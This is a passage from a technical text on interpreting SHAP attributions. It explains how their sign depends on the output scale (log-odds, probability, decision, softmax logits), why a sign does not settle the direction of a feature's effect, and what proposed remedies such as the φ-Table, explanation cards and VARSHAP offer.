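SHAP divides up a single number, so the analyst must first express the model's output as one. *ShapShift* (2026) lists several ways to do this. A regression output can stay as it is, a class label can become an indicator of one class, and a predicted distribution can become a measure of uncertainty such as its entropy. If the output is entropy, a positive SHAP value means the feature made the prediction less certain, whichever class the feature favoured.

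For a two-class model, the output being explained is usually the log-odds, the probability or the yes-or-no decision. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, showed that these three often don't give a feature the same sign, even though an increase in the log-odds always raises the probability and never turns a yes into a no.

They studied logistic and probit regressions with two independent, normally distributed features. Suppose the log-odds of approval are 1 plus income plus savings, with both features measured from their averages. Income has a standard deviation of 2 and savings a standard deviation of 1, and the bank approves anyone with log-odds of at least 0. An applicant has average savings and an income of −0.2, just below average. Their formulas (which use a close approximation to the logistic curve) give these values:

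| Output | Nothing known | Only income known | Only savings known | Both known | SHAP value of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Probability | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 | +0.03 |
| Decision (1 for approval) | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 1.00 | +0.21 |

Kumar and Chandran explain the difference by noting that learning a feature's value both shifts the expected log-odds and reduces the uncertainty about them. On the log-odds scale, only the shift affects the SHAP value, and a below-average income lowers the expected log-odds from 1 to 0.8.

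The chance of approval also depends on the spread of the log-odds. Before we know anything, the log-odds have a standard deviation of about 2.2, and a third of applicants fall below zero. Knowing the income lowers the mean slightly but cuts the standard deviation to 1. Only 21% of applicants with this income fall below zero, so the expected decision rises. The income is unremarkable, so knowing it rules out the very low incomes that would have led to a refusal.

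The same effect occurs with the probability, but it is weaker. Above a probability of one half, the logistic curve flattens as the log-odds rise, so a fall in the log-odds lowers the probability more than an equal rise increases it. Less spread in the log-odds therefore raises the average probability.

If the mean log-odds are 0, the baseline is one half for both the probability and the decision, and reducing the spread of the log-odds has no effect while the other feature is unknown. The sign of a SHAP value can still differ between output scales, because knowing the other feature moves the mean away from zero. For someone with savings of +1 and an income of −0.2, the SHAP value of income is −0.20 in log-odds and +0.11 for the decision.

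Kumar and Chandran simulated one million cases for each of several settings to see how often this happens. The percentages below are the shares of cases in which the sign of at least one of the two features differed between two outputs.

| Mean log-odds | Standard deviations | Log-odds and probability | Probability and decision | Log-odds and decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 21.63% | 21.63% |
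| 0 | 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 17.51% | 21.63% |
| 0 | 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 0.30% | 21.63% |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 10.71% | 16.81% | 23.94% |

When the features hardly vary, all the cases lie on a short, nearly straight part of the logistic curve, and SHAP values for the probability have the same signs as those for the log-odds. When the features vary enormously, almost every probability is close to 0 or 1, and the signs match those for the decision instead. Most real models are presumably somewhere in between. The percentages apply to two independent normal features, so they don't estimate how often signs differ in practice. They do show that signs can differ even in an ordinary logistic regression without interactions or correlated features.

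The feature with the largest magnitude can also change with the output scale. With standard deviations of 2 and 1 and a mean of 0, log-odds and probability disagreed about the top feature in 3.53% of cases, probability and decision in 3.42%, and log-odds and decision in 6.95%. Kumar and Chandran explain this with an applicant who is at +0.1 on two features, one of which varies widely and the other hardly at all. In log-odds, each feature has a SHAP value of 0.1. But knowing the widely varying feature makes approval almost certain, because the other is unlikely to reverse it, while knowing the other feature barely changes the chance of approval. With a mean of 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.05, the SHAP values for the decision are 0.48 and 0.02.

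Global importance is less sensitive to the choice of output. When the two features have standard deviations of 2 and 1, the more variable feature's mean absolute SHAP value is 2.00 times the other's in log-odds, 2.19 times in probability and 2.28 times for the decision. With standard deviations of 5 and 1, the ratios are 5.00, 6.41 and 6.26. The more variable feature ranks first in every case.

Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the output the user acts on. A bank that accepts or rejects applications should explain the decision, and one that estimates its expected losses should explain the probability. Others prefer log-odds. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) argues that probabilities aren't additive in general, so explaining them brings in nonlinear effects that the log-odds may not have.

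*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) adds a practical reason to use log-odds, based on models trained to give very confident answers. When two overlapping cues support a prediction, removing one may lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 while the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. Attributions on the probability scale then make both cues look weak. Switching to log-odds requires no extra model runs, because the existing outputs can be converted. It doesn't make the model additive, though. On one text dataset, an additive approximation to the log-odds had a median *R*² of only 0.33.

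Matching the explanation to its use seems right to me as a default, but the decision is awkward to explain near the threshold. In the two-feature model, a tiny change that turns an approval into a refusal lowers both SHAP values by about 0.5. Far from the threshold, explaining the decision can be the least misleading choice. When the mean log-odds are 1 and the features hardly vary, the model approves everyone and every SHAP value for the decision is zero, but the SHAP value of income for the log-odds is still negative for about half of applicants.

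Saying that a contribution is in log-odds also leaves its baseline ambiguous, because the baseline can be the average of the log-odds or the average probability converted to log-odds. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of log-odds that are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2, but the average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. If learning one more feature's value fixes the log-odds at 1.5, that feature's contribution is negative measured from 2 and positive measured from 1.05. SHAP averages the log-odds when it is applied to a model's log-odds output.

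### Two classes and more

In a two-class model, switching the class being explained reverses the sign of a SHAP value. The probability of refusal is one minus the probability of approval, so a feature with a SHAP value of +0.20 for approval has −0.20 for refusal. Lemaire and colleagues note the same symmetry in their formula for log-odds. Readers can interpret the sign if they know which class the analyst coded as 1. In credit models, that class is often default, so a positive value counts against the applicant.

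With three or more classes, a positive value for a class can accompany a fall in that class's probability. Such models usually compute a number for each class, called a logit, and convert the logits *z* into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose three classes start with equal logits, and a feature then contributes +1, +3 and 0 to them:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
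|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the logit | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| Probability before | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Probability after | 0.114 | 0.844 | 0.042 |

The feature raises class A's logit by 1, but it raises class B's logit by more. Because the probabilities have to sum to one, class A's probability falls by two-thirds. The +1 therefore doesn't mean that the feature made class A more likely.

The predictions don't determine the sign of a single logit contribution. Adding a constant *c* to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by *e*<sup>c</sup>, which cancels. Contributions of 0, +2 and −1 to the logits of classes A, B and C therefore give the same probabilities as +1, +3 and 0, or −2, 0 and −3. Class A's contribution is zero, positive or negative depending on *c*, which can't be inferred from the predictions.

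Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, plot six additive models with one feature and three classes. All six make identical predictions, but the three logits all rise with the feature in one model, all fall in another and oscillate in a third. In an additive model, each feature has its own curve for each class, and the interventional SHAP value for a logit is the height of that curve minus its average height. The SHAP value for the same class and input can therefore be positive in one of these models and negative in another.

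It also affects importance. Lin and Fukuyama rank features with stacked bars of the average absolute SHAP value for each class. If the outputs are logits, the absolute values in the three equivalent sets of contributions above sum to 4, 3 and 5.

In 2023, Lemaire and colleagues also proposed summing absolute values over classes, but they compared each class with all the others together, which removes the arbitrary constant. Two of them, Lemaire and Clérot, later wrote in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) that this sum "should not be used" because it loses the direction for each class. They wanted to measure how similar two cases are, and a sum of absolute values can make two cases look alike even when a feature favours opposite classes in them.

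### Comparing two classes

The arbitrary constant disappears if we explain the difference between two logits. In the example, A minus B is −2 in all three versions, and A minus C is +1. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities, so the feature's contribution lowers the odds of A against B by a factor of about 7.4 and raises the odds of A against C by a factor of about 2.7.

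Explaining the difference between two outputs requires no new software. *Shapley in Context* (2026) points out that the Shapley value is linear, so a feature's SHAP value for the difference is its SHAP value for one output minus its SHAP value for the other. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) had already answered "Why P not Q?" by using the SHAP values for both classes to build an explanation in words. The classes have to stay fixed during the calculation. For images, *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) specifies that the value function follows one class's logit even when hiding part of the image changes the predicted label.

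*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) extracts ten visual concepts from an image classifier's internal representation of beagles. It then uses Integrated Gradients to attribute the difference between the logits for beagle and English foxhound, two breeds the model often confuses, to these concepts. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients on the way from a baseline to the input. The comparison showed that one of the ten concepts strongly favoured foxhound, whereas a reader of a standard importance plot might take every important beagle concept as evidence for beagle.

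Splitting each attribution into its effects on the two logits showed why the breeds are hard to separate. Several concepts raised both logits, presumably because they are typical of hounds, so most of their effect cancelled in the difference between the logits. When the other breed was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the model confuses with beagles less often, more of the concepts raised the beagle logit without raising the other much.

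To check the attributions, Visser and colleagues removed concepts and measured how the difference in logits changed. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the concepts their method ranked highest changed the difference more in the expected direction than removing random concepts did. The method's advantage over the standard importance ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the alternative class, as one would expect, since the standard ranking isn't designed to find them.

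A comparison between two classes doesn't show whether either became more likely. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a model of nearly four million US births in 2011. The model has 12 outcomes: survival, ten causes of death, and all other causes. The usual plot shows each cause relative to survival, and the risk of all 11 causes fell in that plot as birthweight rose to 3,000 grams. A medical expert found this misleading and asked "why risk did not appear to differ more by cause of death".

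The causes did differ, but the plot didn't show this. For the smallest babies, the model's probability of death by accident was lower. Suppose the probability of survival falls from 0.99 to 0.50 and that of a fatal accident from 0.0010 to 0.0008. The ratio of the accident probability to the survival probability rises by nearly 60%, even though a fatal accident has become less likely. A positive SHAP value for "accident rather than survival" would be correct, but it would not mean that low birthweight raises the risk of a fatal accident.

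### Signs that follow the probability

Zhang and colleagues solve this by choosing the constant more carefully. They prove that when one feature changes, ranking the classes by the change in their logits gives the same order as ranking them by the factor by which their probabilities change. In the example, B's logit rises most and B's probability grows by the largest factor. Subtracting a suitable constant can therefore always make the contributions positive for classes that gain probability and negative for those that lose it. Any number between 1 and 3 works here, and subtracting 2 gives −1, +1 and −2.

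Their procedure does this for every value of every feature, using average changes in the logarithm of the probability, and keeps the curves as smooth as possible without changing the predictions. On the corrected plots, the risk of dying from congenital malformations peaked at a birthweight of about 1.5 kilograms, a pattern that medical experts confirmed.

Subtracting the average contribution is simpler, but it can give the wrong sign. Contributions of +1, +3 and −3 to classes A, B and C average 0.33, so class A is left with +0.67, even though its probability falls from 0.333 to 0.119.

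In *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) treat the whole distribution over classes as the output. They object that explaining each class separately ignores how the probabilities depend on each other. In their method, each feature's contribution is a distribution. Adding a contribution means multiplying the current probabilities by it, class by class, and rescaling them to sum to one, as in Bayesian updating. An arbitrary constant becomes a factor common to all classes, so the rescaling removes it. Noé and colleagues prove that their "Shapley composition" is the only attribution that satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency under these rules.

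With three classes, each feature's contribution is an arrow in a plane, and its projection onto a class's direction measures how far it favours that class. Noé and colleagues illustrate this with an iris that a classifier assigns to the species *versicolor*. Petal width and petal length have the longest arrows (1.27 and 1.02), and sepal width and sepal length have much shorter ones (0.36 and 0.28). The petal length arrow projects only about 0.01 onto the *virginica* direction, which they take to mean that petal length hardly affects the probability of that species.

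The arrows' projections can't be read as changes in class probability. Each projection compares a class with the geometric mean of all the classes, so it has the same sign as the class's logit contribution after subtracting the average across classes. If the three species had started out equally likely, an arrow like the one for petal length would have lowered the probability of *virginica* from 0.33 to about 0.28. In the example with +1, +3 and −3, class A's projection is positive while its probability falls. The arrows are a good summary of how a feature moves the whole distribution, but the published examples are small and the estimation method assumes independent features.

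Lin and Fukuyama draw a similar plot for SHAP values. They treat a feature's SHAP values for all the classes as one vector, join the features' vectors end to end, and project the path onto two dimensions. This extends the waterfall plot, which stacks the SHAP values of one prediction as bars, to many classes. If the values are in logits, however, part of the path may reflect an equal change in every class's logit, which does not affect the prediction.

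For someone who only wants to know whether a feature made a class more likely, the simplest solution is to explain the probability of that class, or the log-odds of that class against all the others. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) makes a related point about gradient methods: explaining the softmax output instead of the logit produces a weighted comparison with the other classes. The derivative shows why. If a feature changes the logits at rates *z*′, then

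$$p_A' = p_A\Big(z_A' - \sum_k p_k z_k'\Big)$$

so class A gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average. In the first softmax example that average starts at 4/3, and class A's rate of 1 is too slow. SHAP values for probabilities also have a built-in check. Since the probabilities sum to one, a feature's SHAP values over all the classes sum to zero, and a feature can't favour every class at once.

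### What to report with a sign

Sarpong and Commey end their survey with a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, which they describe as a proposal and not a standard the field has agreed on. Four of the items determine what a sign means:

- the model and the exact output, including the class and whether the output is a logit, a probability or something else
- what counts as one feature, and whether the plot shows signed, absolute or otherwise transformed values
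- the baseline, or the distribution of background cases
- the value function

The remaining items cover sampling, axioms, approximation error, sanity checks, tests of faithfulness and stability, and known failure modes. They help a reader decide how much to trust an attribution.

The cancer study shows why the item on transformed values is included. Before plotting, the study applied a formula intended to exaggerate medium and high SHAP values. With the settings it gives, the formula instead compresses them relative to low values, so a SHAP value of 1 appears less than six times as large as a value of 0.1, rather than ten times. The transformation preserves the signs, and readers can find the problem because the study printed the formula.

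Sarpong and Commey's example is a credit model with 14 features. The output is the probability of default, the background is 1,000 cases from the training data, and the value function is interventional. A reader can tell from this that a positive value means a higher predicted risk of default than the average for those cases, but not what it meant for the loan, because the checklist doesn't include the baseline's numerical value or the decision threshold. I would add both. For models with three or more classes, the survey's default output is the logit of one class, so a report that follows the survey should also name a comparison class or switch to probabilities.

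To describe the 0.80 bank's decision completely, we would say that the applicant's income lowered the approval probability by 0.16 and their debt lowered it by 0.04, relative to the average of 0.80 for past applicants. We would add that the resulting probability, 0.60, was above the threshold of 0.50, so the bank approved the loan.

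## Whether a positive attribution means that raising the feature raises the output

At the bank with the 0.80 baseline, the model adds 0.02 to the approval probability for every extra thousand euros of income. The applicant's income is 8,000 euros below the average, so it has a SHAP value of −0.16. Although this value is negative, a higher income would raise the approval probability.

In a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP value has the same sign as its coefficient for people above the feature's mean and the opposite sign for people below it. If someone below the mean has a positive SHAP value, raising the feature would therefore lower the model's output.

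### The contribution of a value and the effect of a change

A SHAP value compares the output at the feature's present value with the output at other values from the background. The direction of effect is whether the output rises or falls when the feature moves up from its present value and the other features stay fixed. A model with one feature is enough to show that the two can differ. Take

$$f(x) = x^2 - x$$

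with *x* spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, and explain the case *x* = 1. The average of *x*² is 0.75 and the average of *x* is 0, so the baseline is 0.75. The output at *x* = 1 is 0. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the whole difference, −0.75. But the slope at that point, 2*x* − 1, is +1. Raising *x* from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11.

Suppose the output is a health risk and *x* is blood pressure on a standardised scale. The risk is lowest at *x* = 0.5. A patient at 1 is closer to that point than two-thirds of the population, so this patient's blood pressure lowers the predicted risk relative to the average. Raising it would still increase the risk, because it would move the patient further from 0.5.

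| Value of *x* | SHAP value | Output as *x* rises |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to −0.5 | positive | falls |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | negative | falls |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | negative | rises |

The sign of the SHAP value matches the direction of the feature's effect for only the middle third of the population, even though the model has no interactions or correlated features.

### Why the sign can't settle the direction

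Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind (the journal version came out in 2024). It covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** another name for efficiency (the attributions sum to the output minus the baseline).
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

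Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but did not prove one.

The theorem also requires a rich enough class of possible models. For any behaviour near the case that someone wants to test for, the class must include models that behave that way near the case and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, meet this condition. The background must also contain at least one training example whose value of the feature lies outside the neighbourhood of the case.

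To see why these conditions cause trouble, suppose a model uses only income and gives an approval probability of 0.50 at 40,000. Half of past applicants earned 20,000 and half earned 60,000.

| Output near 40,000 | Output at 20,000 | Output at 60,000 | Baseline | SHAP value at 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises with income | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| falls with income | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
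| rises with income | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| falls with income | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

The SHAP value depends on the model's outputs at an income of 40,000 and at the two background incomes, not on the slope near 40,000. Its sign therefore does not indicate whether a small increase in income would raise or lower the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem as a limit on hypothesis tests. Someone wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls near a case, and uses a rule that looks only at the attributions for that case. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule correctly answers "rises" when the output rises, and specificity is the probability that it correctly answers "falls" when the output falls. Both are for the model in the class on which the rule performs worst. The theorem is that

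$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof has three steps:

1. Choose one function that rises near the case and one that falls.
2. Extend each with a straight line outside the neighbourhood, and tilt the line until the average output equals the output at the case. Both models then have an attribution of zero.
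3. The rule now has the same input for both models, so it answers "rises" with the same probability *q* for both. It is right with probability *q* on the rising model and 1 − *q* on the falling one, and these sum to 1. The worst cases can't be better.

The same construction works for other questions, such as whether the output changes at all near the case. A 2021 study of cancer trials interpreted Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment affects survival. Bilodeau and colleagues cite this as an example of overinterpretation.

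The theorem doesn't show how often any of this happens. One awkward pair of models in a large class is enough to bring the sum down to 1, and training may rarely produce such a pair. The theorem also applies only to the attributions for a single case. In the one-feature example, the SHAP value is −0.75 at *x* = 1 and −0.64 at *x* = 1.1. Both values use the same baseline, so the difference of 0.11 is exactly the rise in the output. SHAP values for several nearby cases can therefore reveal more than the theorem's limit for a single case, at least if the model is additive (a sum of one-feature functions).

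### How often the sign is wrong

To move beyond worst cases, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated an error rate for the simple family of models

$$f(x) = a x^n - x$$

where *n* is at least 2 and *a* comes from a standard normal distribution. They explain the case *x* = 1 and assume that the average of *x*ⁿ over the background, *m*, is between 1/2 and 1. Then the SHAP value and the slope have different signs with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5. The two quantities are

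$$\phi = a(1-m) - 1, \qquad f'(1) = na - 1$$

The slope is positive when *a* exceeds 1/*n*, which is at most 1/2. The SHAP value is positive only when *a* exceeds 1/(1 − *m*), which is more than 2. The signs therefore differ whenever *a* is between 1/2 and 2, and this alone happens 29% of the time. (The result also requires *x* to average zero over the background. The proof uses this condition but the proposition doesn't state it.)

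The earlier example belongs to this family, with *a* = 1, *n* = 2 and *m* = 0.75. If *n* and *m* keep those values and *a* varies, the sign of the SHAP value is wrong in 31% of models. The output falls at *x* = 1 in 69% of these models, so someone who answered "falls" every time, without computing a SHAP value, would also be wrong in 31%.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on real data, using five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test cases. To find the true direction for a feature, they moved it up and down by as much as 10% of its range, kept the other features fixed, and checked whether the average output was higher above the original value or below it. They predicted "rises" whenever the attribution exceeded a threshold, and tried 40 thresholds.

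SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. They did no better in a second task, which used the size of the attribution to find the features the output was most sensitive to. Simpler methods based only on the model's behavior near the case, such as the gradient and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

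The direction experiment understates how much SHAP values can show about direction. Its rule applied the same threshold to every feature and case, whether the feature was above or below its average. In a linear model with symmetrically distributed features, this rule would be no better than chance for SHAP and perfect for the gradient. Yet dividing each SHAP value by the feature's value minus its mean would recover the coefficient exactly. The results are good evidence against the common mistake of reading direction from the sign alone, but weaker evidence that SHAP values contain no information about direction.

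In some models, the sign shows whether raising the feature raises the output, provided the reader also knows the feature's value. If the model is additive and its output only rises or only falls as the feature increases, the SHAP value changes sign at one point, which in a linear model is the feature's mean. The output rises with the feature if the SHAP value is positive when the feature is above that point, or negative when it is below.

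The sign is even easier to interpret for yes-or-no features. In an additive model, a positive SHAP value for someone who has a complication means that having it raises the output, and a positive value for someone without it means that having it would lower the output. Interactions can break this rule by reversing a feature's contribution from one case to another.

### Important features without an overall direction

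Analysts often want a single direction for the whole population, such as "income raises the approval probability". *φ-Table* proves that a feature can have a large mean absolute SHAP value and no such direction. The proof uses a model with two independent features, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = a(x_1^2 - 1) + c\,x_2$$

Because the model is additive, the two terms are the SHAP values. The output rises with *x*₁ on one side of zero and falls with it on the other, and the distribution of *x*₁ is symmetric around zero, so the best-fitting straight line through the output has a slope of zero for *x*₁. The slope for *x*₂ is *c*. If both features are normal, *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, the mean absolute SHAP values are 0.97 for *x*₁ and 0.40 for *x*₂, so *x*₁ ranks as more important even though it has no overall direction.

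The paper's proposed remedy is a table that reports importance and direction separately:

1. Select the features with the largest mean absolute SHAP values.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the model's output from those features, with everything in standard deviations. This regression is called a surrogate.
3. Report each coefficient with a confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, call the direction ambiguous.
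4. Report how much of the variation in the model's output the regression explains (its fidelity), and how much the coefficients change when the cases are resampled.

The paper first tested this on synthetic data with known answers. Of the eight features, two had a linear effect, one had a symmetric curved effect, two mattered only through their interaction, two overlapped with others, and one was pure noise. Over 100 replications, the average rank correlation between SHAP importance and the size of the coefficient was only 0.464, and 55.6% of the features that SHAP selected had no clear direction. The table always gave the right sign for the two linear features.

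The 55.6% figure mostly reflects the design, since most of the features had no straight-line effect to find. Results were less extreme for random forests trained on seven real datasets, where the average share of selected features with a clear direction ranged from 64% for bicycle rentals to 100% for two engineering datasets. So important features usually have an overall direction, but an analyst can't assume that any particular feature does. A clear average direction can also hide many exceptions. For the bicycle model, the regression explained only about 40% of the variation in output.

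In a model of Californian house prices, average household occupancy ranked second by SHAP importance, but its regression coefficient was −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.07. Latitude and longitude ranked lower but had large, stable coefficients. Outliers may partly explain the occupancy result. The dataset includes a few districts with hundreds of people per household, which can flatten a fitted line even if the model's output falls steadily over the normal range.

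### Colours and dependence plots

Most people look for the direction of a feature's effect in a plot instead of a regression. The beeswarm plot colours each dot by the feature's value, usually red for high and blue for low. If the red dots are on the right, where SHAP values are positive, readers conclude that raising the feature raises the output. A dependence plot shows the same information more clearly, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical.

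For an additive model, the dependence plot is reliable because it shows the feature's own curve shifted by a constant. The colours in a beeswarm plot are less reliable. For *x*² − *x*, the dots furthest to the right would all be blue, which correctly suggests that the output tends to fall as *x* rises, but at *x* = 1 a small increase in *x* raises the output.

The dependence plot can also mislead if the model isn't additive. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who uses a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. In the dependence plot, most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1, while the values for 53-year-olds are near zero. The doctor might conclude that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53.

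A positive SHAP value does not mean that raising the feature raises the output. Günther and colleagues took one patient and plotted the SHAP value for age against age for the 50 most similar patients. The SHAP value rose with age. But when they varied the patient's age in the model and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell as age increased. This can happen because the prediction is the baseline plus the SHAP values of all the features, and changing the age can change every one of them. The plot shows only the SHAP value for age. In their example, the SHAP value for exercise-induced angina (chest pain during exertion) probably depended on age as well.

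A simplified model shows how this works. Let *x*₁ be age in standard deviations from the mean, and let *x*₂ be +1 for patients with angina and −1 for patients without it. The two are independent, half the patients have angina, and the predicted risk score is *x*₁ − 1.5*x*₁*x*₂. If a patient's age rises by one standard deviation, the changes are:

| | SHAP value of age | SHAP value of angina | Prediction |
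|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with angina | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| Patients without angina | +1.75 | +0.75 | +2.50 |

The predicted risk falls with age for half the population, but the SHAP value of age rises with age in both groups. The dependence plot therefore slopes upwards for everybody, and a beeswarm plot would show all the older patients on the right.

Günther and colleagues propose adding an "explanation card" to the plot to show whether it is safe to read it this way. The card covers a region around the patient, defined by the 50 nearest neighbours. The provider varies the age of every patient in the region, records how each prediction changes, and draws the largest and smallest changes as dotted lines. If the lines are close together and follow the SHAP values, the plot approximately describes the effect of age on the prediction. If they are far apart, the doctor can see that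 it doesn't.

They also prove that a model is close to additive in a region if each SHAP value there depends almost entirely on its own feature. If each feature leaves at most ε of its SHAP value's variance unexplained, some additive model approximates the original with a mean squared error of at most *d*²ε, where *d* is the number of features. With ten features the bound is 100ε, so it is useful only when ε is very small.

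The card is a sensible safeguard, but its dotted lines come from changing the age and rerunning the model, which doesn't require SHAP. A doctor who only wants to know how the predicted risk changes with age could look at those results directly. Günther and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the cards prevent misreadings, and they suggest user studies as future work.

### Ways to find the direction

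The simplest way to learn how a feature affects the output is to change it and run the model again. One extra run shows whether another thousand euros of income would raise an applicant's approval probability. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and prove that it works for detecting whether a feature matters near a given case, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

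In their example, the question is whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Testing this directly, about 20,000 model runs are enough to detect such a change over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The SHAP estimates in their tabular experiments used more, about 50,000 runs per case, because they combined 100 background samples with 500 subsets of features. The number of runs needed for direct testing grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For one feature at a time, about ten runs would be enough.

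Whether raising a feature raises the output depends on the size of the change. A model built from decision trees has a stepped output, so a small rise in income may leave it unchanged while a larger one crosses a threshold. In *x*² − *x*, raising *x* from 0 to 0.5 lowers the output, but raising it from 0 to 1.5 increases it. Changing one feature while keeping the others fixed can also create impossible combinations of values, as with interventional SHAP. A rejected applicant may also be unable to make a change that would improve the prediction.

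Effect plots extend these queries to many values and many people. An individual conditional expectation plot draws one curve per person, showing how that person's prediction changes as the feature varies and the others stay fixed. A partial dependence plot draws the average of those curves. In the angina model, the average curve rises by 1 for each standard deviation of age, even though some patients' predicted risk falls with age. The individual curves show both groups, so it makes sense to look at them before trusting the average.

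The surrogate coefficients in *φ-Table* give a more compact summary, but they can be hard to interpret when features are related. The paper's example of a clear directional reading is a model of buildings' heating needs. The regression explains 93% of the variation in the model's output, and all five confidence intervals exclude zero. The coefficients are −0.27 for surface area and −0.72 for relative compactness. However, every building in that dataset has the same volume, so surface area determines compactness, which falls as the area rises. The two negative coefficients therefore describe changes that can't happen separately.

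Another proposal is to measure attributions from a baseline close to the case. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) object that a SHAP value can change because of people who are nothing like the person it is supposed to describe. They simulated three groups of patients, A, B and C, whose outcome was *x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂. In a second dataset, they changed the formula to *x*₁ − 0.05*x*₁*x*₂ for group C only. For a patient at the centre of group A, the model behaved the same way in both datasets, but the SHAP value of *x*₂ went from positive to negative.

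Moving the baseline closer to the case doesn't by itself make the sign show whether raising the feature raises the output. Suppose we explain *x*² − *x* at *x* = 1, using background values spread symmetrically around 1 with variance *s*². The average output is *s*² and the output at 1 is 0, so the SHAP value is −*s*². It is negative however narrow the spread, even though the output is rising at *x* = 1. The slope's effects above and below the case cancel, leaving only the effect of curvature. A background just below the case would give the right sign. With a baseline of *x* = 0.9, the SHAP value is +0.09, which is the same difference we would get by querying the model directly at 0.9 and 1.

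VARSHAP, Gajewski and colleagues' method, adds random noise around the case and measures how much the variance of the output falls when each feature returns to its actual value. This made the attributions much more consistent between the two datasets, but they measure how sensitive the output is near the case and don't indicate direction either. In a linear model with coefficient *w*, the attribution is −*w*² times the variance of the noise, which is negative whether the coefficient is positive or negative. This is deliberate, since one of the method's axioms requires it to treat rises and falls in the output alike.

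### From the model to the world

All of these remedies describe the model, but researchers often use SHAP to answer a further question: whether raising a feature would raise the real outcome. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. About 42.5% of them treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data, not just about the model. These include studies of which smartphone features customers prefer, which customers are likely to leave, and what makes hotel guests satisfied. One 2023 paper recommended machine learning with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS", the standard method of linear regression.

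If the regression's assumptions hold, a regression coefficient estimates a marginal effect, which is the change in the outcome for a small change in the feature, such as 0.02 in approval probability per thousand euros. A SHAP value is a difference from a baseline, not a rate per unit of the feature. Using it as a marginal effect therefore involves two mistakes. It treats the difference as the model's rate of change, and it assumes that the model matches the world, which it may not.

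Wang and colleagues tested the second step on simulated data, where they knew the true relationships. They checked whether SHAP and LIME correctly showed which way the outcome moves when a feature changes, and whether the two methods ranked features correctly by importance. The explanations often looked accurate on average, but their quality varied widely and some were badly wrong, even when the model predicted well. Correlation between features was the main cause. Interactions and other complexity in the data had little practical effect.

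Good predictions were necessary for good explanations but didn't guarantee them, because equally accurate models can use correlated features in different ways. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training several equally accurate models and checking whether their explanations agree. In their simulations, agreement between explanations was a good sign that they matched the true relationships, especially for the order of feature importance. Agreement between the models' predictions was less informative.

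Comparing explanations across several accurate models is worth doing, but it can't detect an error that all the models share. Suppose customers who phone a company's support line are more likely to leave, because people phone when something has gone wrong. Every accurate model may learn that calls predict leaving, and all the explanations may agree, but closing the support line still wouldn't keep any customers. Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP to propose hypotheses and more rigorous methods to test them. Testing a claim about what would happen if someone changed a feature requires an experiment or a study designed to identify causes.

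## How interactions, correlated features and approximation change the sign

Contributions with opposite signs can cancel within a SHAP value, as they did for the honours student. Suppose a model has two features, A and B. Its output is 0 when neither is known, −0.4 when only A is known, 0.2 when only B is known and 0.6 when both are.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | −0.4 | +1.0 |
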